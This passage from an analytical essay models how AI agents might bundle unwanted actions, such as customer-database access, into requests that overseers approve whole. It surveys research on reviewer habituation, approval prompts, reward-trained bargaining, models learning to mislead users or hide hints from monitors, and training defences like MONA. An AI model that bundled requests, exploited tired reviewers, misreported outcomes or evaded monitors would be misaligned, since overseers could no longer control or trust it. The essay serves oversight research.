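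A designer with a good proposal may want the same thing. If the check is wrong 20% of the time, the reviewer will refuse a fifth of good proposals, and a little more complexity would prevent this. By contrast, a reviewer who starts out only 30% sure that a proposal is good will refuse it unless a fairly reliable check favors it. Bad proposals may then be simple too, because they can be approved only if she checks them and gets the wrong answer.

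Asriyan and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally. All proposals are simple when the reviewer's trust is low and complex when it is high. Complexity distinguishes bad proposals from good ones only when trust is at an intermediate level. The result depends on the reviewer's check being imperfect. If simplifying a proposal let her judge it with certainty, designers would make only good, simple proposals, because she would conclude that anything unclear was bad.

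The designer also chooses the quality, so the reviewer's trust has to match what designers actually do. A worse status quo leads to worse and more complex proposals. In the example, if refusal is worth 2 instead of 4, the reviewer ignores a bad result from any check that is wrong more than about 10% of the time. Romer and Rosenthal's old bridge had a similar effect on the budget. Quality and complexity both rise if the designer's interests move closer to the reviewer's, while competition among several designers makes proposals better and simpler.

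If the model applies to AI agents, an agent has the most reason to submit complicated requests when its overseer already trusts it. The model fits bundles only loosely, because each of its proposals is entirely good or entirely bad, whereas a bundle can be mostly good. Still, it gives overseers a reason not to treat complexity as a sign of a bad request, or simplicity as a sign of a good one.

### Experiments with mixed changes

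Before AI agents were writing much code, researchers tested whether mixing changes makes them harder to review. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) asked 28 people, 12 of them professional developers and the rest graduate students, to review two changes to a small computer game. One change added behaviour for an enemy character, and the other was a refactoring, which reorganizes code without changing what it does. Half the reviewers received both changes in one pull request, and half received them in two. Both groups reviewed the same code, about 100 lines in seven files, with three planted defects.

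| Outcome, 14 reviewers in each group | One mixed request | Two separate requests |
|---|---|---|
| Planted defects found, out of 42 | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Average review time | 14.2 minutes | 13.4 minutes |

Only the difference in false alarms was statistically significant (*p* = 0.03), and even that could be due to chance, because di Biase and colleagues tested several outcomes without correcting for the number of tests. Screen recordings show that reviewers with separate requests opened more of the related files before commenting, so they may have understood the code better, which could explain the difference.

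The result for defects is compatible with the inspection model, because the study tested the effect of mixing two changes and the model is about the size and number of requests. A reviewer can read 100 lines in one sitting, and nobody had to deal with dozens of requests, so neither group is likely to have run out of attention. With so few reviewers, the study could also have missed a fairly large effect. Di Biase and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which students did better when the changes were separate, and another study in which reviewers did much better on small changes than on long, complex ones.

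### What coding agents submit

In one early comparison, coding agents' pull requests combined several purposes more often than human ones did. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code between February and April 2025, and matched them with 567 that the same developers made without it in the same projects. They then classified a sample of the accepted ones by purpose.

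| Measure | With Claude Code | Without |
|---|---|---|
| More than one purpose | 39.9% | 12.2% |
| Median lines added | 48 | 24 |
| Median length of description | 355 words | 56 words |
| Accepted | 83.8% | 91.0% |

Most of this mixing looks useful. The most common combinations paired tests with a new feature, a refactoring or a bug fix, and reviewers usually want tests, as the overseer does in the coding example. The longer descriptions could also help reviewers, but a reviewer in a hurry may read the agent's description instead of the change itself. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) found that review effort depended more on how much code a request changed and how widely the changes were spread, while acceptance depended more on how the request was presented.

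Larger pull requests seem to fail more often. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, studied 33,596 pull requests from five agents and found that maintainers had merged 71.5%, ranging from 43% for GitHub Copilot to 83% for OpenAI's Codex. The unmerged ones tended to change more lines and files, although the difference was modest. One maintainer rejected a request because "This is a LOT to review" and asked for smaller ones. If reviewers often respond like this, an agent has a reason to keep its requests small rather than hide something in a large one. But size may not be the cause, since agents also did worst on difficult kinds of work, such as making programs faster.

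A merged request also doesn't show that anyone read it carefully. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that only 39.7% of these requests, which date from December 2024 to July 2025, drew a review or comment from an account other than the author's. Developers may still have carefully checked some of the others before submission, because several agents submit work through the account of the developer who launched them.

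Agents also make unnecessary changes. *Refactoring Runaway* (2026) examined agents' fixes for reported problems and used a language model to assess any refactoring mixed in. Depending on the agent and setup, 50% to 71% of the fixes contained at least one refactoring that the model classified as unnecessary or unsafe. Such refactoring resembles the rewrite in the coding example. However, human developers mixed refactoring into their fixes more often than the agents did.

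Mixed requests like these do not by themselves show that an agent is bundling strategically. A developer may have asked for several things at once, or the agent may have copied a common human habit. An agent that bundled strategically would add more unwanted changes when the reviewer had to accept or reject the whole request than when the reviewer could reject changes individually. None of these studies varied the reviewer's veto to test this. Whether training could produce such behaviour is a separate question.

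### How approval becomes a habit

Reviewers may also become less careful as they gain experience with agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' code. Between their earliest and latest reviews, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The typical request did not get smaller, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period.

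The reviewers might have had good reasons to approve more. For example, they could have learned which tasks to give an agent, so that its work needed less correction. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), confirmed the rise in approvals but did not find the predicted decline in the effort reviewers put into wording their comments, which makes carelessness a less certain explanation.

A more reassuring study, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* by Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), found that over half of agents' merged pull requests had no human review in mid-2025, but that by early 2026 the share had fallen towards the rate for human-written code, about 14%. Both trends could be real, with more requests getting a reviewer while each reviewer becomes easier to satisfy. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that whether agents' requests get more or less independent review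 than human ones depends on whether the developer who launched the agent counts as an independent reviewer.

Users approve single commands almost automatically. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this figure alone is weak evidence of how carefully people read them. To test this, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

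This is strong evidence that people approve small requests without reading them, and it fits the bottom row of the inspection table. The decline over a session is less certain, because testers who clicked through quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts. The testers were also not working on their own projects, where a mistake would have had consequences for them. Anthropic used the results to support a change to its product, in which an automated check now approves or blocks most commands by default. That check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The software developer Simon Willison accepted that it was better than constant prompts but pointed out that 11% still got through.

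Smaller studies suggest why people stop reading. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had not made the command's effect clear. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often automatic approval leads to harm.

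Users who turn off approval prompts may still be paying attention. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer Claude Code users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have switched from approving actions in advance to watching the agent and stepping in. This works for mistakes that the user can undo, but it comes too late for an action such as sending an email to a customer.

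In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents running on Anthropic's models, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, a reviewer who checked only irreversible actions would see one in every 125 and have much more time for each. But the reviewer would first need a reliable way to identify them. Claude itself classified the actions in the study, often with little information about the wider system. It also judged them one at a time, so the 0.8% doesn't include harm that comes only from a combination of actions.

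### When to ask for approval

According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of permission requests. A plan covers many actions, and its size alone would make users more likely to let problems through, but it arrives at a natural stopping point, before the agent has done the work. One careful reading can also cover everything that follows.

A plan also gives the user more information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares ways of asking for approval and finds that prompts for single commands, the most common kind, give the least information, often just the command on one line. The user can see the command but not how it fits into the task. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, several participants described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more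 than they were asked to do. A plan that listed the extra work would let the user object to it.

The gap between 39% and 3% doesn't prove that people find harmful actions more often in plans than in single prompts. Users may reject a plan because they have changed their minds or want a different design, and an agent can depart from a plan after users approve it. A fair test would put the same harmful action in a plan for some users and in a single prompt for others.

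An overseer can also check the work partway through. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) calculate when an agent should stop and ask. Many agents let users check only the finished job, so if an early mistake spoils the later steps, the user has to trace it and wait while the agent repeats the work. If each step has a 95% chance of being right, ten steps will all be right 60% of the time, but thirty steps only 21% of the time. Checking every step avoids the repeated work but takes time even when nothing is wrong. Their method chooses the stopping points that minimize the user's expected total time, so the agent asks more often when errors are likely and repairs are slow.

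In an experiment, 48 participants supervised simulated agents on shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Each participant tried both checks along the way and a single check at the end. Tasks took 13.54% less time on average with checks along the way, and 39 participants (81%) preferred that approach. No group approved every step, so the experiment does not show how much time the method saves compared with step-by-step approval.

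It also tested a different problem from hidden bundling. The simulated agents made mistakes that spoiled the result, such as failing to replace an out-of-stock item, and the method assumes that if the current step is right, all the earlier ones were too. Unwanted access to a customer database would not spoil the repair, so a user who checked only whether the service was working could approve every checkpoint without noticing the access. The checkpoint would also need a list, short enough to read, of everything the agent had changed or gained access to since the last one.

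## Whether training would teach an AI agent to bundle

Coding agents already mix several purposes in many of their requests, but nobody has shown that they do it because it gets unwanted changes approved. Training could teach them to bundle for that reason. Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and the better-rewarded ones become more likely.

### When reward favours bundling

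Suppose the agent in the coding example faces a package veto and can request either the repair alone or the repair bundled with the rewrite and the database access. The overseer would accept either request. If the reward is the agent's own score for the actions it carries out, the repair earns 6 and the bundle earns 14.

If the agent sends the bundle with probability *p*, its average reward is 6 + 8*p*. In a simple version of the standard training method, each update raises the log-odds of the bundle in proportion to 8*p*(1 − *p*). This is positive for any *p* between 0 and 1, so the agent bundles more and more often. Even if the agent has no intention to deceive and its request lists all three actions honestly, training will favour the bundle because it earns 14 rather than 6.

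This result depends on several conditions:

- The reward depends on what the agent carries out after approval. If every approved request earned the same reward, adding the rewrite would gain nothing.
- The agent chooses which actions go into a request.
- The overseer approves or refuses each request as a whole. With an item veto, the overseer would strike the extra actions and both requests would earn 6.
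- Some action is worth more to the agent than to the overseer, who would refuse it alone, and another action is valuable enough to the overseer to make up for it.
- The agent sends bundles often enough for training to reinforce them.

The last condition could fail at the start of training. By this formula, an agent that bundles once in a thousand requests learns about 250 times more slowly than one that bundles half the time. However, the agent can learn the bundle one addition at a time. Adding the rewrite raises its reward from 6 to 11, and then adding the access raises it to 14. The overseer approves the request at each stage.

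The agent would also need a reason to value the extra actions, since no developer would deliberately reward it for having access to a customer database. Access could become valuable if it made later tasks easier and the reward counted those tasks. The code rewrite could become valuable if an automated style check contributed to the reward.

An item veto removes the reward for bundling but does not penalize it. If an agent asks for the rewrite and the overseer strikes it, the agent still earns 6, so it may keep asking. It will still learn to leave out the tests.

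A capable model might also bundle without any such training. With accurate information about its own objective and a fair estimate of what the overseer wanted, it could compare the fifteen possible requests in a few lines of reasoning. Its training data probably included descriptions of riders and omnibus bills. Qwen3-Next-80B was bad at this kind of comparison in the bargaining games described earlier, but stronger models do better at bargaining.

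### Models that learned to bargain

Researchers were training programs to bargain years before today's language models. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues collected 5,808 conversations in which two people divided books, hats and balls. Each person had private values for the items, adding up to 10 points, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. The researchers trained a small neural network to imitate these conversations, then used reinforcement learning to raise its score against a fixed copy of the imitator. Their strongest version also simulated how a conversation might continue before choosing what to say.

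| Result | Imitation only | Reinforcement learning and simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Average score against the imitator | 5.4 | 8.3 |
| Average score against people | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| Average score against people, agreed deals only | 6.2 | 8.0 |
| Negotiations with people that ended in a deal | 76.5% | 57.2% |

Lewis and colleagues found "numerous cases" in which their models feigned interest in a worthless item and later gave it up as a concession. In their example, two hats were worth 5 points each to the model and everything else was worth nothing. The model asked for everything except the ball, and the person negotiating with it refused. It then asked for only the hats and got all 10 points.

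They do not report how often this happened or whether the imitator did it too, so we can't tell how much of it came from the reward. A model could also open by asking for nearly everything without planning to concede anything. Still, the tactic could work against an item veto. An agent could ask for something it has no use for, expecting that an overseer who strikes it will be more relaxed about the rest.

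Hard bargaining worked less well against people, who often preferred no deal to giving in, even though they got nothing without a deal. The imitator gave in more easily, so training against it taught the model to repeat demands that people rejected. An agent trained against a simulated overseer who accepted any request worth at least 0 might similarly ask real overseers for too much. Further training on real approvals would probably correct this by teaching the agent how much overseers will tolerate.

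More recently, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, trained a language model with 4 billion parameters on six games, rewarding it only for the final outcome. In one game, a worker and a recruiter negotiated salary, holiday and three other job terms. The two sides usually cared about different terms, so the best deals traded one term for another. Training raised the model's score in this game from 0.479 to 0.594 out of 1, and its score in the game with books, hats and balls from 0.583 to 0.656.

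Training on rewards alone did not work in a game of bargaining over second-hand goods. The untrained model rarely opened with an aggressive offer, so there was little for the reward to reinforce. Hua and colleagues first had to train it on examples of better bargaining. Reinforcement learning then helped, and the final score was 0.583, up from 0.318. An agent that never bundled might be equally slow to discover that bundling increases its reward.

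Hua and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had no training on these games. It scored 0.590 in the job game, almost the same as the trained small model. Across all six games it averaged 0.708, compared with 0.619 for the small models trained on each game. This supports the idea that a capable model could find profitable trades by reasoning. But Hua and colleagues found that leading models often gave up their position after little resistance or revealed private information without being asked. Training a model to be an agreeable assistant may therefore work against bundling.

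*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports a larger effect. A 30-billion-parameter model trained on economic outcomes earned more than twice the reward of much larger models, including GPT-5.4.

These experiments show that rewards can teach a model to trade and to push for better terms, but bundling past an overseer is a somewhat different skill. In the job game, both sides can gain from a trade, as in a logroll, so a high score does not show that the model forced anything unwelcome on the other side. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) notes that earlier research found language models weaker at the cooperative reasoning needed to reach deals that benefit both sides. An agent may need less of that skill to add the database access to a repair than to offer tests in exchange for a rewrite, because it gives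 up nothing by adding the access.

A bargaining skill may not carry over to approval requests, either. When Hua and colleagues trained a model on the job game, its scores in the other five games rose by only 0.026 on average. Training it to schedule meetings lowered its score in the job game to 0.311.

### Models that learned to win approval

The bundle in the coding example gets approved without deception, because it includes something the overseer wants. Other research examines whether models learn to win approval they do not deserve. Much of it concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first model to earn high predicted ratings.

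Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used this method to train a model to answer questions about long stories. They also trained a model to write programs, but there were too few human ratings of programs for a second model to learn from, so they rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. People had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. They approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' work after the training than before, though it was hardly any more accurate. In one version of the story task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.

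However, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious problems in the code. The code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions no longer had enough context to answer. The model that scored the answers did not see the stories at all. Training could therefore reward answers for sounding plausible, but it could hardly reward them for being correct.

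Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems in one of the three set-ups and switched to a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they no longer found the model gaining reward at the expense of accuracy. They didn't find that effect when they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again either, so the original result seems fragile. They did not repeat the tests with people or rerun the programming task. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but argue that the original experiment is weak evidence of how strong that incentive is in normal practice.

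In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on approval from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book something for a user and got an error that the user could not see. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of making it. In another, 2% of users gave approval when the model encouraged their harmful habits. The model learned to recognize these users from their background information and encourage their habits, while mostly giving other users proper advice.

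Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and the background information hinted at which ones were gullible. The experiment therefore shows that models can learn to target people, but it doesn't measure how often they do so in practice. A bundling agent could similarly learn to add the database access only for overseers who tend to approve it. A developer who tested the agent with careful reviewers would then not see this behaviour.

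*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that RLHF increased false positive claims by a Llama model, especially when the model did not know the truth. An agent would bundle more effectively if it misled its overseer. If it persuaded the overseer that the access did 1 point of harm instead of 4, it could add 3 more points of harm to the same request.

But an agent has a reason to bundle only if its reward depends on what it gets approved, as well as on winning approval. An agent rewarded only for approvals would do best by proposing whatever the overseer was most likely to accept, which is probably the repair alone.

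### Rewarding each step by approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that stops later results from rewarding earlier steps. The agent's reward for each step includes an overseer's judgment of how useful the step looks for the future, but does not depend on what happens afterwards. Ordinary reinforcement learning also credits a step with the rewards that follow it.

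They designed the method to prevent what they call multi-step reward hacking, in which at least two steps together earn a high reward in a way the designers would not want. They compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings:

- A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but so simple that bad programs passed them. With MONA, it earned less reward but wrote better programs, as measured by separate tests.
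- A language model removed an applicant's nationality from a loan application, then decided on the loan using its edited version. Nationality predicted the right answer perfectly in the invented data. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary, and a monitor missed this. With MONA, nationality no longer affected its decisions.
- A simple program moved boxes around a grid and was meant to push one into a hole. With ordinary training, it learned to block a camera with one box so that it could score twice. With MONA, it pushed in one box as intended.

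In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), Heath used the original researchers' data for a neural-network version of the camera task to confirm a hacking rate of 91.5% with ordinary training and 0% with MONA. He then replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned to judge steps from examples. In the best run, the agent still never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. Heath attributes this to too little training, since the run had 1,536 training steps and the original experiments had about a million.

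MONA has drawbacks even with a good overseer. The agent will not learn a plan that works for reasons the overseer cannot foresee, and Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend the method for today's systems. The protection also disappears if the overseer's judgment depends on outcomes. When the researchers judged each summary in the loan task by the decision that a fixed copy of the model made from it, the model went back to hinting at nationality.

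None of these settings involved bundling, but some of the tactics described earlier take several steps. For example, an agent could make the repair depend on the rewrite, and later use this to argue that the overseer must approve both. It could also delay a repair until it wanted something else, or stop making repairs after an overseer struck an item. Each tactic benefits the agent only through a later approval, so MONA should remove the reward for it. MONA should also remove any reward that database access brings by making later tasks easier, unless the overseer judges that benefit worth having.

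It would not stop an agent from putting unwanted actions in a single request, because the request is one step. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. For an agent that asks permission, this means limiting the size of each request.

What the agent learns also depends on how the overseer judges requests. If the overseer only approves or rejects, it gives the repair and the full bundle the same answer, because it accepts both. If it instead scores each request by its own payoffs, the bundle gets 0, the repair gets 6, and the repair with the tests gets 11. An agent rewarded only by that score would learn to offer the repair and the tests, even though the overseer still has only a package veto. If the reward added the agent's own points to the overseer's, the best request would be the repair, the rewrite and the tests, worth 9 points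 to the agent and 9 to the overseer. Both results require accurate scores, and an agent trained on the scores might learn to inflate them.

### An experiment that would settle more

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies an agent that chooses at each point whether to act or ask for help, and an overseer who chooses at the same time whether to trust or oversee. If the agent asks and the overseer chooses to oversee, the overseer can replace the agent's action or shut the agent down.

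They prove that an agent that gains by acting without asking cannot make the overseer worse off by doing so, provided the game meets two conditions. One shared quantity must track how each side's choices change its own payoff, and the overseer must not benefit simply from being asked. They then trained two copies of a 30-billion-parameter model, one as the agent and one as the overseer, on tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. The agent learned to ask at 99.4% of risky points and 3.9% of safe ones.

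This is encouraging, but it does not test bundling, because another model, which the training did not change, proposed the actions one at a time. Both copies also shared a single reward, so no action could be good for one and bad for the other. A weaker version of Overman and Bayati's proof allows for private rewards, but the overseer can then lose up to 4*κ*/(1 − *γ*), where *κ* is the largest private reward or penalty at each step and *γ* is the weight on the next step relative to the present one. With *κ* at 1 point and *γ* at 0.9, the limit is 40 points, which offers little protection.

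Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies veto granularity during an agent's training. A fairly simple one could give the agent a list of possible actions, its own payoff for each, and enough information to estimate the overseer's payoffs. The agent would choose which actions to request, and its reward would be its total payoff from those approved. A program could play the overseer, accepting any request worth at least 0 to the overseer under a package veto and striking any harmful action under an item veto.

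Parts of this already exist. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), language models negotiate over five issues, and one party at a time proposes a complete deal for the others to accept or refuse. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) uses private payoffs that add up across issues, as in the coding example.

If the repair is worth 6 to the overseer, an agent with no overseer and an agent facing a package veto will both choose the repair, the rewrite and the access, so we could not tell whether the second agent had learned anything about the veto. If the repair is worth 5, we predict that the two agents will choose differently.

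| Veto during training | Predicted request | Overseer | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | repair, rewrite, access | −1 | 14 |
| Package veto | all four actions | 4 | 12 |
| Item veto | repair | 5 | 6 |
| Item veto, but the agent can link actions | all four, linked | 4 | 12 |

The tests are a useful sign of bundling because the agent's only reason to offer them is to get something else approved. The payoffs should change from one task to the next so that the agent can't memorize which actions to combine. Each requested action should also lower the agent's score slightly, perhaps by 0.1 points. Otherwise, under an item veto, the agent could keep requesting unwanted actions without penalty.

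The instructions should not suggest the tactic. *IB-RL* (2026), another study of reinforcement learning in negotiation, told its model to "concede low-value items strategically", so any such concessions could have come from the instructions instead of the reward.

Researchers would measure how often the agent asked for harmful actions, how often it got them, whether it offered the tests, and what the overseer ended up with. They should take the same measurements before training to see whether the model already bundles by reasoning. After training, they could tell the agent that the veto had changed. An agent that adjusted its requests at once would probably be reasoning about the veto, while one that kept making the same requests would have learned a habit.

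The hypothesis would lose support if agents trained under the package veto asked for no more harmful actions, and offered no more tests, than agents trained under the item veto. It would also lose support if harmful requests rose equally under both vetoes, which would suggest that training had made the agents greedier in general.

A negative result would mean little if the agents never tried bundling. Suppose a run has 200 steps with 144 requests each, figures taken from Hua and colleagues' settings. An agent that bundles once in 1,000 requests would produce about 29 bundles if that rate did not change. An agent that bundles once in 100,000 requests would have only about a 25% chance of producing any. Some runs should therefore begin with examples of bundles. If bundling then declined under the package veto, even though a bundle earned 12 points and the repair alone earned 6, that would be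 much stronger evidence against the hypothesis.

A positive result would need a follow-up with human overseers, who might refuse bundles that a program would accept.

### What an overseer can do that a president cannot

In the cases so far, the overseer could only accept or refuse what the agent proposed. A president who vetoes a spending bill is in roughly this position, because only Congress can send another. But a company can usually tell its agent to make the repair and nothing else. It can also ask a different agent, give the job to an engineer, or have the agent retrained.

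If one of these options would give the overseer something worth *f* after a refusal, the overseer will accept only requests worth at least *f*. In the next table, the repair is again worth 6 to the overseer, and the agent gets nothing from a refused request.

| What the overseer can get after refusing | Value | Agent's best acceptable request | Overseer | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | repair, rewrite, access | 0 | 14 |
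| The repair, after a delay that costs 5 | 1 | all four actions | 5 | 12 |
| The repair, immediately | 6 | repair, rewrite, tests | 9 | 9 |
| The repair and the tests, immediately | 11 | repair, tests | 11 | 4 |

In the third row, the package veto gives the overseer more than the 6 points an item veto would. The agent can no longer use the repair to get the access approved. It can still offer the tests in exchange for the rewrite, but in the last row it has nothing left to trade.

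The agent therefore has leverage only to the extent that the overseer would find it hard to get the wanted work another way. For routine work, the overseer may need only a minute to type a new instruction. Getting the work another way is much harder if a service is failing at night, customers are losing money, and only the agent knows the code well enough to fix it quickly. An instruction to make only the repair also fails if the agent has made the repair depend on the rewrite, or if the overseer believes a false claim that it has.

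Asking a different agent helps if that agent would send a better request. A copy of the same model may send the same bundle because it has had the same training. But if two agents compete for the job, and each earns reward only when the overseer chooses its request, each has a reason to offer the overseer a little more than the other does. In the coding example, they could keep raising their offers until they reach the repair and the tests, worth 11 to the overseer. This competition would fail if the agents learned to make the same offer and share the work.

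The greatest difference from politics is that a developer can retrain the agent. A president can't change what legislators want, but a developer can stop rewarding the agent for database access. But the developer has to notice the problem first, and the overseer is often a customer who can complain or switch products but can't retrain the agent. Penalizing the bundles that a monitor catches may also teach the agent to send bundles that the monitor misses. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, filtering out bad conversations sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

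A legislature also has its own mandate from voters. Courts often respect how it divides a bill because it has a right to decide what to propose, and a rider may be something voters want. An agent has no such mandate or right, so its overseer has more authority over it than a president has over a legislature. But the overseer has no more leverage than a president if the work is urgent and there is no other way to get it done.

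The comparison with legislatures may understate the risk in one respect. Congress passes only a few large spending bills a year, and its members change. Copies of one agent could send thousands of requests a day, and a developer could train the next version on the overseers' answers. With that much data, training could teach the agent when bundling works, even if it rarely does.

An overseer's alternatives can also get worse over time. If agents write most of a company's code, fewer engineers will know it well enough to make an urgent repair themselves. Each refusal then does the company more harm, as with Romer and Rosenthal's old bridge. A company could limit this by keeping some engineers familiar with its most important systems, or by making sure a second agent from another developer could take over.

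## Veto procedures compared

An item veto stops the agent in the coding example from using the repair to win approval for the database access. It also rules out trading the rewrite for the tests, a trade that would leave both sides better off. Several other procedures aim to prevent the first but allow the second. All of them come from politics or theory, so we can only infer how they would work with an AI agent.

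### Taking turns to strike items

Fox and Polborn devised a procedure they call the alternating line-item veto. The proposer submits a list. The vetoer either accepts it or strikes some items and returns the rest to the proposer, who then has the same choice. They continue until one side leaves the list unchanged or nothing remains. Neither side can restore an item that the other has struck.

We can find the outcome by starting with the shortest lists and working backwards. In the last column, the overseer's payoff comes first.

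| Items left | Whose turn | Best choice | Final payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | either | stop | 6, 6 |
| Repair, tests | agent | strike the tests | 6, 6 |
| Repair, rewrite | overseer | strike the rewrite | 6, 6 |
| Repair, rewrite, access | overseer | strike the rewrite and the access | 6, 6 |
| Repair, rewrite, tests | either | stop | 9, 9 |
| All four | overseer | strike the access | 9, 9 |

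Suppose the agent proposes the repair, the rewrite and the tests. The overseer wants to strike the rewrite and keep the other two, for 11 points. An ordinary item veto would allow that, but here the list would go back to the agent, which would then strike the tests and leave the overseer with 6. So the overseer accepts the full list and gets 9. The agent won't strike the tests from the full list either, because the overseer would then strike the rewrite.

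The agent gains nothing by adding the access, because the overseer strikes it and keeps the other three actions. The agent could threaten to strike the repair unless it also got the access, but it would lose 6 points by carrying out the threat.

Fox and Polborn prove that under the alternating veto, the equivalent bill always passes in their model when different parties hold the two branches. In a single round, no other veto they study gives a higher average. Over many rounds, none is worse at sustaining cooperation, because the parties lose little when cooperation breaks down. With the example's figures and an even chance that one party holds both branches, sustaining cooperation requires each party to value the next period at 83% or more of the present one, compared with 67% under an ordinary item veto. Fox and Polborn know of no government that uses the alternating veto.

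The procedure also requires that the agent can still withdraw the tests. If the agent has already submitted them in a finished pull request, the overseer can strike the rewrite, keep a copy of the tests and ignore the agent's reply. So the overseer and the agent would have to agree on the list before the work started, perhaps as a plan.

#### Items that one side can shrink

The result changes if the overseer can reduce an item as well as strike it. Suppose the overseer can halve the rewrite, which would lose the overseer 1 point and give the agent 2.5. If the agent offers the repair, the rewrite and the tests, the overseer halves the rewrite and gets 10. The agent accepts because it gets 6.5, more than the 6 it would get by striking the tests and losing the rest of the rewrite.

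An agent that foresees this will offer the access in place of the rewrite. The repair, the access and the tests are together worth 7 to each side, and the overseer accepts them because striking the access would also lose the tests. Each side got 9 before the overseer could halve the rewrite, so that power leaves each side 2 points worse off and gives the agent standing access to customers' data.

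Fox and Polborn describe a different response. In their example, the executive can shrink the legislature's good project, so the legislature protects it by adding to the bill a bad project that the executive wants. The legislature would strike the bad project if the executive shrank the good one, so the executive leaves both alone. The bad project then becomes law, although it harms one party more than it benefits the other.

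### Asking the proposer to accept what is left

*Poderes de agenda condicionales en América Latina* (Tsebelis and Alemán 2007, a translation of a 2005 article) surveys the veto rules of 18 Latin American countries. In Colombia, Panama and Paraguay, the president could strike parts of a bill but could not enact the rest without Congress. Congress, as the proposer, could reply only once, either by overriding the veto and enacting the original bill or by voting to accept what was left. If it did neither, no part of the bill became law. The presidents of Argentina and Brazil, by contrast, could enact the parts they had not struck, as under an ordinary item veto.

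Under no partial enactment, the overseer makes the last offer, which the agent can accept or refuse. If the agent requests the repair, the rewrite and the tests together, the overseer strikes the rewrite. The agent accepts the repair and the tests because they are worth 4 to it and a refusal is worth 0, and the overseer gets 11. It is now the overseer, not the agent, who uses the repair to get the other side to accept something it doesn't want, in this case the tests. An agent that expects this requests only the repair, and both sides get 6.

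The agent can avoid the problem by making two requests, one for the repair and one for the rewrite and the tests.

| Second request, after the overseer's strikes | Overseer | Agent | Agent's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite and tests | 3 | 3 | none needed |
| Tests only | 5 | −2 | refuses |
| Rewrite only | −2 | 5 | accepts |

The overseer can't keep the tests without the rewrite, because the agent would refuse and the overseer would get nothing from the second request. The overseer therefore leaves that request intact, and the two requests give each side a total of 9. The agent has its own reason to keep the repair separate, so nobody has to force it.

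If the repair were worth less than 2 points to the agent, a single request would work just as well, because the overseer would know that the agent would rather lose the repair than write the tests for nothing. Fox and Polborn suggest that splitting proposals may work less well when there are many projects.

Ten of the countries that Tsebelis and Alemán surveyed let the president rewrite a vetoed bill. In Uruguay, the president's changes became law unless three fifths of the legislature rejected them within 30 days. The president made 34 changes to the 2000–2004 budget, affecting 37 articles. Legislators unanimously rejected six of the changes and took no action on the other 28, which became law.

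An overseer with this power could add the tests to a request for the repair. The agent would accept because it would get 4 points rather than none, and the overseer would get 11. This overseer is close to being the proposer, but it still has to wait for the agent to make a proposal it can rewrite.

### Offering a menu

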